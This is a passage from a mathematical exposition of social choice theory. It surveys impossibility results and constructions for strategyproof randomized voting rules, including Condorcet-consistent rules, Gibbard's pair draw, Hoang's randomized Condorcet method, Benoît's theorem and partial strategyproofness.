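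Even without the restriction to rank-based rules, there is a limit once a third of the voters may dissent. Lederer shows that, with at least four alternatives, no rule that is k-unanimous for k = n/3, rounded up, can be strategyproof for a utility function and its renamings if u(1) − u(2) < u(2) − u(m). Six voters are enough to see why. Let two of them rank a, b, d, c, two b, c, d, a and two c, a, d, b, and let four first places win for certain. Each pair can make its second choice win by putting it first, and voters with the same ranking must not gain by doing so together. This gives three inequalities about the same lottery:

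- p(a) × (u(1) − u(2)) ≥ p(c) × (u(2) − u(4)) + p(d) × (u(2) − u(3))
- p(b) × (u(1) − u(2)) ≥ p(a) × (u(2) − u(4)) + p(d) × (u(2) − u(3))
- p(c) × (u(1) − u(2)) ≥ p(b) × (u(2) − u(4)) + p(d) × (u(2) − u(3))

The sum of the three inequalities cannot hold if u(1) − u(2) is smaller than u(2) − u(4), whatever lottery the rule chooses. All three concern a single profile, so the argument does not need rank tables. The argument also applies to every Condorcet-consistent rule, since Condorcet-consistency implies k-unanimity.

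## Electing the Condorcet winner for certain

RD^k and OMNI* give voters with one strong favourite no reason to misreport, but a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner gives even some of these voters a reason to do so. Lederer proves that with four or more alternatives, no symmetric restriction on the utility functions makes such a rule strategyproof. With three alternatives, there is one narrow exception.

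### The most that full strategyproofness allows

Gibbard's pair draw, which holds a majority vote between two alternatives drawn from a hat, elects a Condorcet winner with probability 2/m. There are m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the Condorcet winner belongs to m − 1 of them. It wins whenever one of these comes up, so its probability is

(m − 1) / (m(m − 1)/2) = 2/m.

This probability is 2/3 with three alternatives and 1/5 with ten. In *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Brandt, Lederer and Romen prove that with three or more voters, no SD-strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a higher probability than the pair draw does. With at least three alternatives, the pair draw is also the only anonymous and neutral SD-strategyproof rule that guarantees this probability.

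The pair draw pays for this by sometimes electing alternatives that nobody should want. With 101 voters and ten alternatives, the extremes are:

| Rule | Lowest probability of a Condorcet winner | Highest probability of an alternative to which all voters prefer some other one |
|---|---|---|
| RD | 0% | 0% |
| Even draw among all alternatives | 10% | 10% |
| Two random alternatives, one random ballot decides | 10.1% | 17.8% |
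| Pair draw | 20% | 17.8% |

RD can give a Condorcet winner no chance, because a Condorcet winner may be nobody's favourite. The 17.8% for the pair draw arises when every voter ranks a first and b second, since b then loses only to a and wins 8 of the 45 possible pairs. With at least four alternatives and five voters, any SD-strategyproof rule that guarantees a Condorcet winner probability α must, at some profile, give at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1) to an alternative that all voters rank below the same other alternative. Among anonymous and neutral rules, only mixtures of RD and the pair draw never exceed this minimum.

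To prove the 2/m limit, Brandt, Lederer and Romen average a rule over all ways of permuting the voters and renaming the alternatives. The averaged rule is anonymous and neutral, and it guarantees a Condorcet winner at least as much probability as before. By Barberà's theorem, it is a mixture of a supporting size rule and a point voting rule. Under a supporting size rule, an alternative receives at most 2/(m(m − 1)) from each of its m − 1 pairwise comparisons, or at most 2/m in total.

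Point voting rules do worse because the probability they give an alternative depends only on its own places on the ballots. Suppose two voters report a, b, c and a third reports b, c, a, so that a is the Condorcet winner. If one of the first two voters reported c, b, a instead, b would be the Condorcet winner. The places of b would be unchanged, so its probability would be too. The rule must therefore give both a and b at least the guaranteed probability at the original profile, so the guarantee cannot exceed 1/2, compared with 2/3 for the pair draw.

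If neutrality is not required, other rules can match the pair draw's probability of electing a Condorcet winner. For example, one can arrange the alternatives in a circle, draw one of the m neighbouring pairs at random and hold a majority vote between the two. Each alternative belongs to two of these pairs, so a Condorcet winner again wins with probability 2/m.

### Relaxing strategyproofness instead

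Lederer instead requires the rule to elect the Condorcet winner with certainty, and protects fewer voters. With at least four alternatives and five, seven, or at least nine voters, no Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof for even one utility function and the functions obtained from it by renaming the alternatives. The largest set U for a neutral Condorcet-consistent rule is therefore empty.

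The proof is easiest to follow if we rescale utilities so that the favourite is worth 1 and the last choice 0. Lederer shows separately that no Condorcet-consistent rule can protect

- voters whose second choice is worth more than 1/2, or
- voters whose second-to-last choice is worth less than 1/2.

Every utility function on four or more alternatives belongs to at least one of these groups. If the second choice is worth at most 1/2, the second-to-last choice is worth less than 1/2, because the voter likes it less. Evenly spaced utilities belong to both groups.

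### Settling for a second choice

The argument for the first group is the same as the one that ended the previous section, but with three voters instead of six. There are four alternatives, and each voter's second choice has value s and third choice has value t. The voters rank a, b, d, c; b, c, d, a; and c, a, d, b. By two votes to one, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, while d loses to all three. There is no Condorcet winner, so the rule may choose any lottery p.

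Each voter can turn their second choice into the Condorcet winner by swapping it with their favourite. Honesty is best only if the lottery is worth at least s to that voter:

| Voter | True ranking | False ballot | Certain winner | Condition for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, d, c | b, a, d, c | b | p(a)(1 − s) ≥ p(c)s + p(d)(s − t) |
| 2 | b, c, d, a | c, b, d, a | c | p(b)(1 − s) ≥ p(a)s + p(d)(s − t) |
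| 3 | c, a, d, b | a, c, d, b | a | p(c)(1 − s) ≥ p(b)s + p(d)(s − t) |

Each of a, b and c appears once on the left and once on the right with the factor s, so adding the three conditions gives

(p(a) + p(b) + p(c))(1 − s) ≥ (p(a) + p(b) + p(c))s + 3p(d)(s − t).

If s is above 1/2, this is impossible. Any probability on a, b or c makes the right side too large, and so does any probability on d, because s is greater than t. So at least one voter gains by misreporting, whatever lottery the rule chooses. Adding more alternatives alongside d in the middle of the rankings does not change the argument.

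### Creating a cycle to avoid a third choice

Voters whose second choice is worth at most 1/2, including those whom RD^1 protects, have no reason to settle for it in this way. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, they can gain from a different misreport, which stops an alternative they dislike from winning.

Lederer uses five voters, who report these rankings:

- Voter 1: a, d, b, c
- Voter 2: c, d, a, b
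- Voter 3: b, d, c, a
- Voter 4: a, b, c, d
- Voter 5: c, b, a, d

Again a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, this time by three votes to two, and d loses to all three by the same margin. The last two voters cancel each other out in the votes among a, b and c, but both rank d last. The first three voters all rank d second, and d would be the Condorcet winner on their ballots alone.

Now suppose that one of these ballots is false. If voter 1 truly ranks a, d, c, b and the others are honest, the true profile has a Condorcet winner, c, which is voter 1's third choice. By moving c to last place, voter 1 reverses the vote between b and c and creates the cycle. Voters 2 and 3 could be in the same position:

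| Voter | True ranking | Winner if honest | False ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, d, c, b | c | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | c, d, b, a | b | c, d, a, b |
| 3 | b, d, a, c | a | b, d, c, a |

All three false ballots lead to the same profile and hence to the same lottery p. For voter 1, honesty is best only if t, the value of c for certain, is at least as much as the lottery is worth. This gives

p(b)t ≥ p(a)(1 − t) + p(d)(s − t).

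The right side is the chance of something better than c, and the left side is the risk of ending up with b. Adding the matching conditions for voters 2 and 3 gives

(p(a) + p(b) + p(c))t ≥ (p(a) + p(b) + p(c))(1 − t) + 3p(d)(s − t),

which is impossible if t is below 1/2. With more than four alternatives, the extra ones again go next to d, and t becomes the value of the second-to-last choice.

In this half of the proof, the voters' true rankings always yield a Condorcet winner. The evidence that real elections usually have one therefore does not rule out manipulation, since a false ballot can create a cycle that the true rankings do not contain. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* confirms that electing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof if the rule admits only profiles that have one, but an election would then need some way to refuse ballots that produce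 a cycle.

The two kinds of voter gain from different misreports at different profiles. Some Condorcet-consistent rules can therefore still meet the weaker condition that Brandt and Lederer study, which rules out only misreports that benefit the voter under every utility function.

### Larger groups, and why six and eight are missing

Lederer extends the two cases to more voters by adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings. The voters in each pair cancel each other out in every majority vote, so each profile keeps its Condorcet winner or its cycle. The first case then covers every odd number of voters from three up, and the second covers every odd number from five up.

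With an even number of voters, changing one ballot can turn a majority into a tie but cannot reverse it. Lederer therefore replaces each voter with two who have the same ranking and lets both misreport together. This works because voters with the same true ranking cannot gain by misreporting together under a U-strategyproof rule. With this doubling, the first case starts at six voters and the second at ten.

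With three, six or eight voters, only the first case applies. The proof then excludes Condorcet-consistent rules that protect voters whose second choice is worth more than 1/2, but does not rule out the others. With four voters, neither case applies. These exceptions may only reflect the method of proof, since Lederer gives no rule that takes advantage of them.

### The exception: three alternatives and equal gaps

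With three alternatives, the second choice is also the second-to-last. The two cases then rule out values above 1/2 and values below 1/2, but not 1/2 itself. This value means that the two utility gaps are equal:

u(1) − u(2) = u(2) − u(3).

For these voters, Lederer shows that a simple rule works. The *Condorcet rule*, COND for short, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws evenly among all the alternatives. With equal gaps, an even draw among three alternatives is worth exactly as much as the second choice for certain. A misreport can then change the outcome in three ways, none of which benefits the voter:

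- **One Condorcet winner replaces another.** If x wins under an honest ballot and y after the misreport, the voter must have reversed the vote between them. A voter who truly preferred y to x would already have supported y in that vote, so this voter prefers x and loses by the change.
- **An even draw replaces a Condorcet winner.** The draw is worth as much as the voter's second choice, so this pays only if the honest winner is the voter's last choice. But an honest ballot already opposes that alternative in both of its pairwise votes, and a false one cannot weaken it further.
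- **A Condorcet winner replaces an even draw.** This pays only if the new winner is the voter's favourite. An honest ballot already supports the favourite in both of its votes, so a false one cannot make it win.

Lederer traces the rule to Richard Potthoff's *The Problem of the Three-Way Election*, which suggested it in 1970 as a simple and strategyproof rule for three alternatives, three years before Gibbard's theorem on rules without chance. In 1976, Peter Gärdenfors proved the first impossibility theorem on Condorcet-consistency and strategyproofness, for rules that elect sets of alternatives.

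### Why no other rule works

A Condorcet-consistent rule that is strategyproof for all voters with equal gaps must agree with COND at every profile where no pairwise vote is tied. When there is a Condorcet winner, this is true by definition. For the cycle with three voters, the conditions in the first table, without d and with s = 1/2, become p(a) ≥ p(c), p(b) ≥ p(a) and p(c) ≥ p(b), so all three probabilities must be 1/3.

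Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, but the rule does not give all three the same chance of winning. Then at least one alternative is more likely to win than the one it beats. Say a is more likely to win than b. For voters who rank b, c, a, the last choice is then more likely to win than the favourite, so if their utilities are equally spaced, they would prefer c to win for certain. If enough of them swap b and c on their ballots, c beats b as well as a and becomes the Condorcet winner.

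Lederer counts the ballots to show that there are enough such voters. The margin of a pairwise vote is the difference between the two sides' votes. The voters who rank b, c, a outnumber those who rank a, c, b by half the sum of two margins, b's over c and c's over a. If that many voters make the swap, b's margin over c falls by the whole sum, so c then beats b by exactly as much as it beats a. The voters who swapped all have the same true ranking and all gain, which U-strategyproofness does not allow.

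When votes can tie, COND is not the only possible rule, and it can give poor results. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, a, c. The vote between a and b is tied, so there is no Condorcet winner, and COND elects c with probability 1/3 although everybody ranks it last. Lederer describes a variant that gives two alternatives probability 1/2 each whenever each has exactly half the first places, and otherwise agrees with COND. This variant is also Condorcet-consistent and strategyproof for the same voters. With an odd number of voters, no vote between two alternatives can tie, and COND is the only possible rule.

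### When the gaps are not quite equal

Any departure from equal gaps breaks COND. The even draw differs in value from the second choice by

(u(1) + u(2) + u(3))/3 − u(2) = ((u(1) − u(2)) − (u(2) − u(3)))/3.

If the upper gap is larger, the voter prefers the draw to their second choice and may try to create a cycle. Brandt, Lederer and Romen give a suitable pair of profiles in their proof that Condorcet-consistent rules cannot be SD-strategyproof. Three voters have the rankings acb, bca and cab, so c is the Condorcet winner. If the first voter reports abc instead, the majority preferences form a cycle. If this voter's utilities for a, c and b are 1, 0.49 and 0, reporting honestly gives them a utility of 0.49, and the draw gives them an expected utility of about 0.497.

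If the utility gap between a voter's second and third choices is larger than the gap between their first and second, the voter does better in a cycle by making their second choice win, as the voter with utilities 3, 2 and 0 does in Lederer's three-voter example. With an odd number of voters, no other Condorcet-consistent rule avoids this problem for utility functions with unequal gaps.

Exactly equal gaps are as unlikely as any other single utility function, so nobody could rely on this result to keep real voters honest. But the gains from misreporting under COND are small when the gaps are nearly equal. With three alternatives, a misreport raises a voter's expected utility by at most a third of the difference between the two gaps. A voter who values their second choice at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 can gain at most about 0.067, and only when a single ballot can create or remove a Condorcet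 winner. If the second choice is worth 0.9, the most they can gain is about 0.27.

### Randomised Condorcet voting

COND treats all profiles without a Condorcet winner alike, which is crude when there are many alternatives. Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, studies a more refined method, which several researchers had discovered independently. To compare two lotteries, one draws an alternative from each and checks which one a majority prefers. The method chooses a lottery that wins this comparison at least as often as it loses, whichever other lottery it faces. Such a lottery always exists, and there is only one if no pairwise vote is tied.

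If there is a Condorcet winner, the chosen lottery elects it for certain. In a three-way cycle, the lottery gives each alternative probability 1/3. Hoang's randomised Condorcet method is therefore the same as COND when there are three alternatives and no ties. With more alternatives, the two can differ. In one of Hoang's examples, x beats y, y beats each of z₁, z₂ and z₃, each of z₁, z₂ and z₃ beats x, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ form a cycle. COND gives all five alternatives probability 1/5. Hoang's method gives x and y 1/3 each and splits the remaining 1/3 equally among z₁, z₂ and z₃, so x and y have the same probability as they would if z₁, z₂ and z₃ were a single alternative.

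Hoang shows that the method discourages misreporting, but under a different account of what voters want. A voter prefers one lottery to another if an alternative drawn from the first is more likely to be better than one drawn from the second than to be worse. The sizes of the utility gaps do not matter here, and the resulting preferences can run in circles. For such voters, no misreport pays when the true profile has a Condorcet winner x:

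1. A false ballot can only reverse majorities that the voter truly agrees with. Any alternative that now beats x is therefore one the voter likes less than x, and any alternative the voter likes more still loses to x.
2. The method's lottery must do at least as well as x in the majority comparison. It must therefore be at least as likely to elect something that beats x as something that loses to x.
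3. The lottery is then at least as likely to give the voter something worse than x as something better.

This comparison ignores how much a voter gains or loses, as Lederer's five-voter profile shows. Voter 1 truly ranks a, d, c, b and gets c for certain by being honest. If voter 1 misreports to create the cycle, the result is an even draw among a, b and c. Voter 1 prefers a to c and c to b, and a and b are equally likely, so there is no gain in Hoang's sense. But with utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for a, d, c and b, the misreport raises the voter's expected utility from 1 to 4/3.

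Even in Hoang's sense, the protection does not extend to manipulation by groups whose members have different rankings. Using four alternatives and seven voters, Hoang proves that under every Condorcet-consistent rule, such a group can gain at some profile with a Condorcet winner. The randomised Condorcet method prevents this if the voters' true preferences follow a common left-to-right order of the alternatives. This holds even if voters may cast ballots that violate the order, which matters in politics because voters might refuse restrictions on their ballots.

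Another version of the method also accounts for the size of each majority. Brandt calls its results *maximal lotteries* and gives an example with five voters, two with the ranking a, b, c, two with b, c, a, and one with c, a, b. The majorities form a cycle in which b beats c by four votes to one, while a beats b and c beats a by three to two. The maximal lottery gives a probability 3/5 and b and c 1/5 each. By Lederer's uniqueness result, this version cannot be strategyproof for all voters with equal gaps between their utilities. For example, a voter with utilities 2, 1 and 0 for b, c and a gets expected utility 3/5 from this lottery. If this voter swaps b and c on the ballot, all three majorities become three to two, and the method draws evenly among the alternatives, which raises the voter's expected utility to 1.

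### Rules that use only the majority relation

*Tournament solutions* are rules that depend only on which alternative wins each pairwise vote, or whether the vote is tied. COND and the randomised Condorcet method are examples. Lederer notes that the impossibility theorem excludes a great many tournament solutions, because for these rules unanimity leads to Condorcet-consistency.

This holds because moving a Condorcet winner x to the top of every ballot does not change who wins any pairwise vote, so the rule must choose the same lottery as before. By unanimity, x wins for certain on the new ballots, so it must also have won for certain on the original ones. With at least four alternatives and the numbers of voters covered by the theorem, no unanimous tournament solution is strategyproof for any utility function and its renamings.

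The pair draw is also a tournament solution, and it is strategyproof for every utility function. The only reason it does not contradict the theorem is that it is not unanimous.

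## Voters who are nearly indifferent between their two favourites

Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner fail for almost every utility function, but f², the rule for four voters that Lederer found by computer, elects near-unanimous favourites and still protects voters whose upper gap is only half their lower one. It is natural to ask how small the upper gap can get before no rule works. Lederer's last theorem gives a partial answer, in terms of the ratio

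t = (u(1) − u(2)) / (u(2) − u(3)).

A voter with utilities 3, 2 and 0 has t = 1/2, and one with utilities 51, 50 and 0 has t = 0.02. When t is small, a voter loses almost nothing by switching from their favourite to their second choice, and gains a lot if this keeps the third choice from winning.

### The theorem

RD gives an alternative with n − k first places a probability of (n − k)/n. Lederer proves that rules which protect voters with a small t can hardly promise more. Take at least three voters and three alternatives, any k from 1 to n − 1 and any ε > 0. If t ≤ ε/2, no ex post efficient rule that is strategyproof for the utility function and its renamings can guarantee a probability of

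(n − k)/n + ε

to every alternative that n − k voters rank first.

With 100 voters and t = 0.02, ε can be 0.04. No such rule can then guarantee a probability of 0.94 to an alternative with 90 first places, or 0.14 to one with ten. RD gives them 0.9 and 0.1. When ε = k/n, the guarantee for an alternative with n − k first places is a probability of 1, so the theorem rules out k-unanimity whenever t ≤ k/(2n). If ten of the 100 voters may dissent, k-unanimity is impossible for every t up to 0.05, the value of t for a voter with utilities of 21, 20 and 0.

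A planner who wants to protect voters with every positive t cannot guarantee any more than RD does. This bound applies only to guarantees, so a rule may still give an alternative a probability greater than its share of first places at particular profiles. For example, a dictatorship is safe for every voter and elects the dictator's favourite with certainty, but it guarantees nothing to an alternative that 90 of 100 voters rank first, since the dictator may be one of the other ten.

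The ratio t also does not depend on utilities below third place. A voter with utilities 100, 99, 98 and 0 is nearly indifferent between their two favourites in the ordinary sense, but has t = 1 because the gap between their second and third choices is just as small. We can conclude little about such voters from the theorem, but Lederer's earlier result on rank-based rules covers them because it compares the gap between first and second place with the gap between second and last.

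### Profiles with two efficient alternatives

An alternative is *efficient* if there is no other alternative that all voters prefer to it. The proof begins with profiles where a group S ranks x first, everybody else ranks y first, and only x and y are efficient. For example, if the voters in S report x, y, z and the others report y, z, x, then all voters prefer y to z, so z is not efficient.

At these profiles, an ex post efficient rule must divide all the probability between x and y, and the order below first place has no effect on the division. If a voter who ranks x first could raise x's probability by rearranging the rest of the ballot, they would gain, because the added probability would come from y. Strategyproofness rules this out. It also prevents the reverse rearrangement from raising x's probability, so the probability is the same under both ballots.

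The probability of x therefore depends only on S, x and y. S *secures* α for x against y if the probability of x is at least α. Under RD, a group always secures a probability exactly equal to its share of the voters. Lederer shows that under any rule covered by the theorem, the probabilities that different groups secure must add up almost as they do under RD, with an error that depends on t.

### Shrinking a group

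Lederer's *contraction* step takes two overlapping groups, S and T, which together include every voter. Suppose S secures α for x against y, and T secures β for y against z. Then the voters in both groups secure at least α + β − 1 − t for x against z. Under RD they would secure exactly α + β − 1, so the step loses at most t.

The proof compares four profiles:

| Voters | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
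| In S only | x, y, z | z, x, y | z, x, y | z, x, y |
| In both groups | x, y, z | y, z, x | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| In T only | y, z, x | y, z, x | y, z, x | z, x, y |

Every ballot ranks any other alternatives below these three, so they have probability zero. At R1, x wins with probability at least α, and at R2, y wins with probability at least β. We want the probability of x at R4, where the voters in the overlap rank x first and everybody else ranks z first.

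Each group of voters can turn R3 into one of the other three profiles by misreporting together. The voters in each group share a true ranking, so they must not gain from this misreport. We can rescale the utilities of the first three places to 1 + t, 1 and 0. Let p be the lottery at R3 and q the lottery at R4.

- The voters in S only could report x, y, z and so produce R1. Their second choice, x, would then win with probability at least α, so honesty requires (1 + t)p(z) + p(x) ≥ α.
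- The voters in both groups could report y, z, x and produce R2, where their second choice, y, wins with probability at least β. This requires (1 + t)p(x) + p(y) ≥ β.
- The voters in T only could report z, x, y and produce R4. Their second choice, z, wins there whenever x does not, so (1 + t)p(y) + p(z) ≥ 1 − q(x).

The probabilities at R3 sum to one, so adding the three left sides gives 2 + t. Hence 2 + t ≥ α + β + 1 − q(x), or

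q(x) ≥ α + β − 1 − t.

Lederer derives the same inequality with a longer argument, which uses a small linear program to bound how much the voters who are only in T can expect at R3.

The rankings at R3 form the same kind of cycle as in the three-voter example at the start. Each group would be nearly as happy with its second choice as with its favourite, so each needs a lottery that makes its last choice unlikely. But each of the three alternatives is some group's last choice. If t were large, each group's chance of getting its favourite would make up for this risk, and we could infer little about R4 from the inequality.

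### Enlarging a group

The *expansion* step works in the other direction. Suppose S and T share no voters, S secures α for x against y, and T secures β for z against y. Then S and T together secure at least α + β − 2t for z against y.

| Voters | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | x, y, z | y, x, z | x, y, z | z, x, y |
| T | y, z, x | z, y, x | z, y, x | z, y, x |
| Everybody else | y, z, x | y, z, x | y, z, x | y, z, x |

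This time the voters' true rankings are those in R1, R2 or R4, and a misreport leads to R3. As before, p is the lottery at R3 and q is the lottery at R4.

At R1, the voters in T get their favourite, y, with probability at most 1 − α, and otherwise their last choice. They could produce R3 by putting z first, so honesty requires

(1 + t)(1 − α) ≥ (1 + t)p(y) + p(z).

The voters in S are in a similar position at R2, which gives the same condition with β in place of α and p(x) in place of p(z). After replacing p(y) by 1 − p(x) − p(z), the two conditions become

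- p(x) + t/(1 + t) × p(z) ≥ α
- p(z) + t/(1 + t) × p(x) ≥ β.

Adding them gives p(x) + p(z) of at least α + β − t, because t/(1 + t) is less than t and the two probabilities sum to at most 1.

At R4, the voters in S rank z first and x second. They must not gain by reporting the ranking x, y, z, so (1 + t)q(z) ≥ (1 + t)p(z) + p(x). Therefore q(z) falls short of p(x) + p(z) by less than t. Combining the two losses gives q(z) ≥ α + β − 2t.

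### Repeating the steps

Suppose that, with 100 voters and t = 0.02, a rule did guarantee 0.94 to an alternative with 90 first places. Two groups of 90 that leave out different voters overlap in 80. By the contraction step, those 80 voters secure at least

0.94 + 0.94 − 1 − 0.02 = 0.86.

Combining the 80 with another group of 90 leaves 70 voters, who secure a probability of 0.78. Each contraction removes ten voters and lowers the secured probability by only 0.08, so after eight contractions a group of ten secures 0.30. The other 90 voters all rank the rival alternative first, so the rule guarantees that alternative a probability of 0.94. The two probabilities add up to 1.24, which is impossible.

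For small groups, Lederer uses expansion instead. If any ten voters could always secure a probability of 0.14 for their favourite, two such groups together would secure 0.24, three would secure 0.34, and nine would secure 0.94. The remaining ten voters would secure 0.14 for their favourite, so the probabilities would add up to 1.08, which is impossible.

These examples are simple because ten divides 100. When the group size doesn't divide the number of voters, the proof alternates between expansion and contraction. Suppose 30 first places guaranteed 0.34. Expansion gives 0.64 to a group of 60 and 0.94 to a group of 90, and contraction then leads to the same contradiction. Lederer's method resembles Euclid's algorithm for finding a common divisor, because the number of voters left over shrinks each time until it divides n.

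The excess over RD never falls below ε in this process. Combining two groups adds their excesses, each at least ε, and loses at most 2t. The theorem requires 2t to be at most ε so that the new group's excess is also at least ε.

### How far a rule can depart from RD

The proof uses the guarantee only at profiles with two efficient alternatives, x and y. For anonymous and neutral rules, it therefore limits each one's probability from above and below. The probability of x depends only on how many voters rank it first, and any probability x loses goes to y, which is subject to the same upper limit. If ℓ of the n voters rank x first, its probability must be within 2t of ℓ/n. With t = 0.02, an alternative that 90 of 100 voters rank first must win with a probability between 0.86 and 0.94.

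The numbers in the first example exceeded 1 by a wide margin, which suggests that 0.94 is not the best possible bound. We can repeat the calculation with an unknown guarantee g for 90 voters. Each contraction now costs 1.02 − g, so the last ten voters secure g − 8 × (1.02 − g). Adding g for the other 90 must not give more than 1, so

10g − 8.16 ≤ 1,

and g can be at most 0.916. When k divides n and is less than half of it, the same calculation gives an upper limit of (n − k)/n + t × (n − 2k)/n.

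Some departure from RD is still possible. For three alternatives and t at most 1, one such rule draws three voters with probability t and applies RD^1 to their ballots, so two first places are enough to win. Otherwise, it uses RD. The rule is safe for voters whose ratio is t, because each voter drawn faces the same choice as in the earlier mixture of RD and Lederer's three-voter rule.

With t = 0.02, at least two of the three voters drawn belong to a given group of 90 about 97.4% of the time. An alternative with 90 first places therefore wins with a probability of at least

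0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.974 ≈ 0.9015.

So a rule that is safe for these voters can guarantee slightly more than RD, but at most 0.916. This rule's gain over RD and the largest gain the theorem allows are both proportional to t. For most purposes the difference between 0.9015 and 0.916 hardly matters, because both are well short of electing the 90 voters' favourite with certainty.

### When all but one voter agree

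For 1-unanimity, Lederer obtains a better bound by following the proof more closely. If n − 1 voters agree on a favourite, they secure 1. Each contraction with another group of n − 1 then removes one voter and loses t, so n − 2 voters secure 1 − t, n − 3 voters secure 1 − 2t, and so on. After n − 2 contractions, a single voter secures

1 − (n − 2)t.

But the other n − 1 voters rank the rival alternative first, so 1-unanimity requires it to win with probability 1. The single voter must therefore secure probability 0, which is a contradiction if (n − 2)t is below 1. With five voters and t = 0.3, for example, groups of four, three, two and one would secure probabilities of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1.

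Lederer prints the condition for this impossibility as u(1) − u(2) ≤ (u(2) − u(3))/(n − 2), but the inequality must be strict, because the impossibility is false when the two sides are equal. At equality, the argument shows only that a single voter secures at least zero, as every voter does, so it gives no contradiction. With four voters, f² is ex post efficient, 1-unanimous and safe at t = 1/2, which equals 1/(n − 2). With three voters, RD^1 has the same properties at t = 1. Lederer's observation that f² matches the bound is also consistent only with a strict inequality.

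### Benoît's theorem

This bound strengthens a result from Jean-Pierre Benoît's 2002 paper *Strategic Manipulation in Voting Games when Lotteries and Ties Are Permitted*. No SD-strategyproof rule for three or more alternatives can satisfy Benoît's condition of *near unanimity*, which is the same as 1-unanimity.

For the rules considered here, the impossibility also follows quickly from Gibbard's work. A rule that satisfies near unanimity is unanimous, so if it is SD-strategyproof it must be a random dictatorship. Any voter who might be chosen as dictator can then stop an alternative that all the others rank first from winning for certain, by ranking something else first, which violates near unanimity. Lederer describes Benoît's approach as part of the study of rules that select a set of alternatives, and as deriving voters' preferences over such sets from their utility functions.

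Lederer also concludes from Benoît's result that every SD-strategyproof rule has some chance of electing an alternative that all but one voter rank last. This holds only for unanimous rules, such as random dictatorships, where the one voter who likes the alternative may be drawn. Gibbard's pair draw is SD-strategyproof but not unanimous, and with three or more voters it never elects such an alternative, because the alternative loses every pairwise vote.

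Lederer's version requires strategyproofness only for one utility function and those obtained from it by renaming the alternatives, provided that t is below 1/(n − 2). But it also assumes ex post efficiency, which the proof uses to confine the probability to two alternatives at a time.

Lederer believes that this assumption is mild, because in Benoît's setting strategyproofness and near unanimity together already imply as much efficiency as the proof needs. But a rule that is strategyproof for only a single utility function satisfies a much weaker condition, and nobody has shown that such a rule would have to be efficient in the same way.

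### The range that remains open

The same counting improves the bound for larger k. If a rule is k-unanimous, each contraction can remove up to k voters at a cost of t. It takes ⌈n/k⌉ − 2 contractions to reduce the group to k voters or fewer, where ⌈n/k⌉ is n/k rounded up. For k below n/2, the impossibility therefore holds whenever

t < 1/(⌈n/k⌉ − 2).

With 100 voters and three alternatives, this compares with Lederer's theorem and Lederer's rules as follows:

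| k | Theorem excludes t up to | Counting contractions excludes t below | Lederer's rules work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0102 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 34 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |

Every 1 in the last column comes from OMNI*. For k = 1, drawing four of the 100 voters at random and applying f² to their ballots is safe for t between 1/2 and 2. RD^1 is safe for every t from 1 upwards.

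For three alternatives, the question is settled once a third of the voters may dissent, because the impossibility ends exactly where OMNI* begins to work. The gap between the values of t that we can exclude and those for which we have a rule is widest for 1-unanimity. With 100 voters, the highest value we can exclude is about a fiftieth of the lowest value for which we have a rule. With 1,000 voters, it is about a five-hundredth, because the highest excluded value falls to 1/998 while the lowest value with a rule stays at 1/2.

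Sampling works for any such rule, so the true threshold for 1-unanimity cannot rise as voters are added. It might keep falling towards zero or stay at 1/2 from four voters on. If it keeps falling towards zero, a large electorate could be certain to elect a candidate whom all but one voter ranked first, even if voters hardly cared which of their top two won.

Even less is known about four or more alternatives, because f² is defined only for three. Voters with evenly spaced utilities have t = 1, but RD^1 is not safe for them. If there are at least four voters, the contraction argument does not rule out a 1-unanimous rule that is safe for voters with evenly spaced utilities, but none of Lederer's rules has both properties.

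Lederer leaves open whether the theorem's bound is the best possible, but points out that earlier impossibility results rule out the most obvious candidates for a better rule, which are the rank-based and Condorcet-consistent rules. A better rule would have to depend on how each voter orders the alternatives, as f² does, and sometimes pass over a Condorcet winner.

Lederer takes these results to mean that a rule can be both decisive and strategyproof only if voters have clear favourites. The theorem supports this for very small t. But a voter with utilities 3, 2 and 0 has no very clear favourite, and with three alternatives f² is strategyproof for that voter while still electing any alternative that all but one of the voters rank first.

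## Bounding the ratio between utilities: partial strategyproofness

Each of Lederer's rules has its own condition on the utility gaps, which makes it hard to compare how much protection two rules give. In *Partial Strategyproofness*, Mennle and Seuken express this protection as a single number between 0 and 1. They developed the measure for lotteries that assign objects to people, but it also works for voting rules.

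### The ratio condition

In an assignment problem, people rank objects such as school places or subsidised flats, and each person receives one object without paying for it. An assignment mechanism turns the rankings into a separate lottery for each person, whereas a voting rule produces one lottery for everybody. The gap formula applies to both because in each case a person compares the lottery from an honest report with the lottery from a misreport.

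To state the condition, we first shift the utilities so that the worst object is worth 0. A utility function then qualifies for the bound r if

r × u(a) ≥ u(b)

whenever the person prefers a to b. It is enough to check neighbouring ranks, so each choice may be worth at most r times the one just above it. Utilities of 3, 1 and 0 qualify for every r from 1/3 up, and utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for every r from 2/3 up.

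A mechanism is *r-partially strategyproof* if nobody whose utility function satisfies the bound for r can gain by misreporting. This is U-strategyproofness with U as the set of those utility functions. U is symmetric, grows with r, and contains every utility function at r = 1. A mechanism's *degree of strategyproofness* is the largest r for which it is r-partially strategyproof.

The condition becomes demanding when there are many objects, because the ratios multiply. With ten objects and r = 1/2, the ninth choice can be worth at most 1/256 of the favourite. Someone with evenly spaced utilities from 9 down to 0 satisfies the condition only if r is at least 8/9.

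### The Probabilistic Serial mechanism

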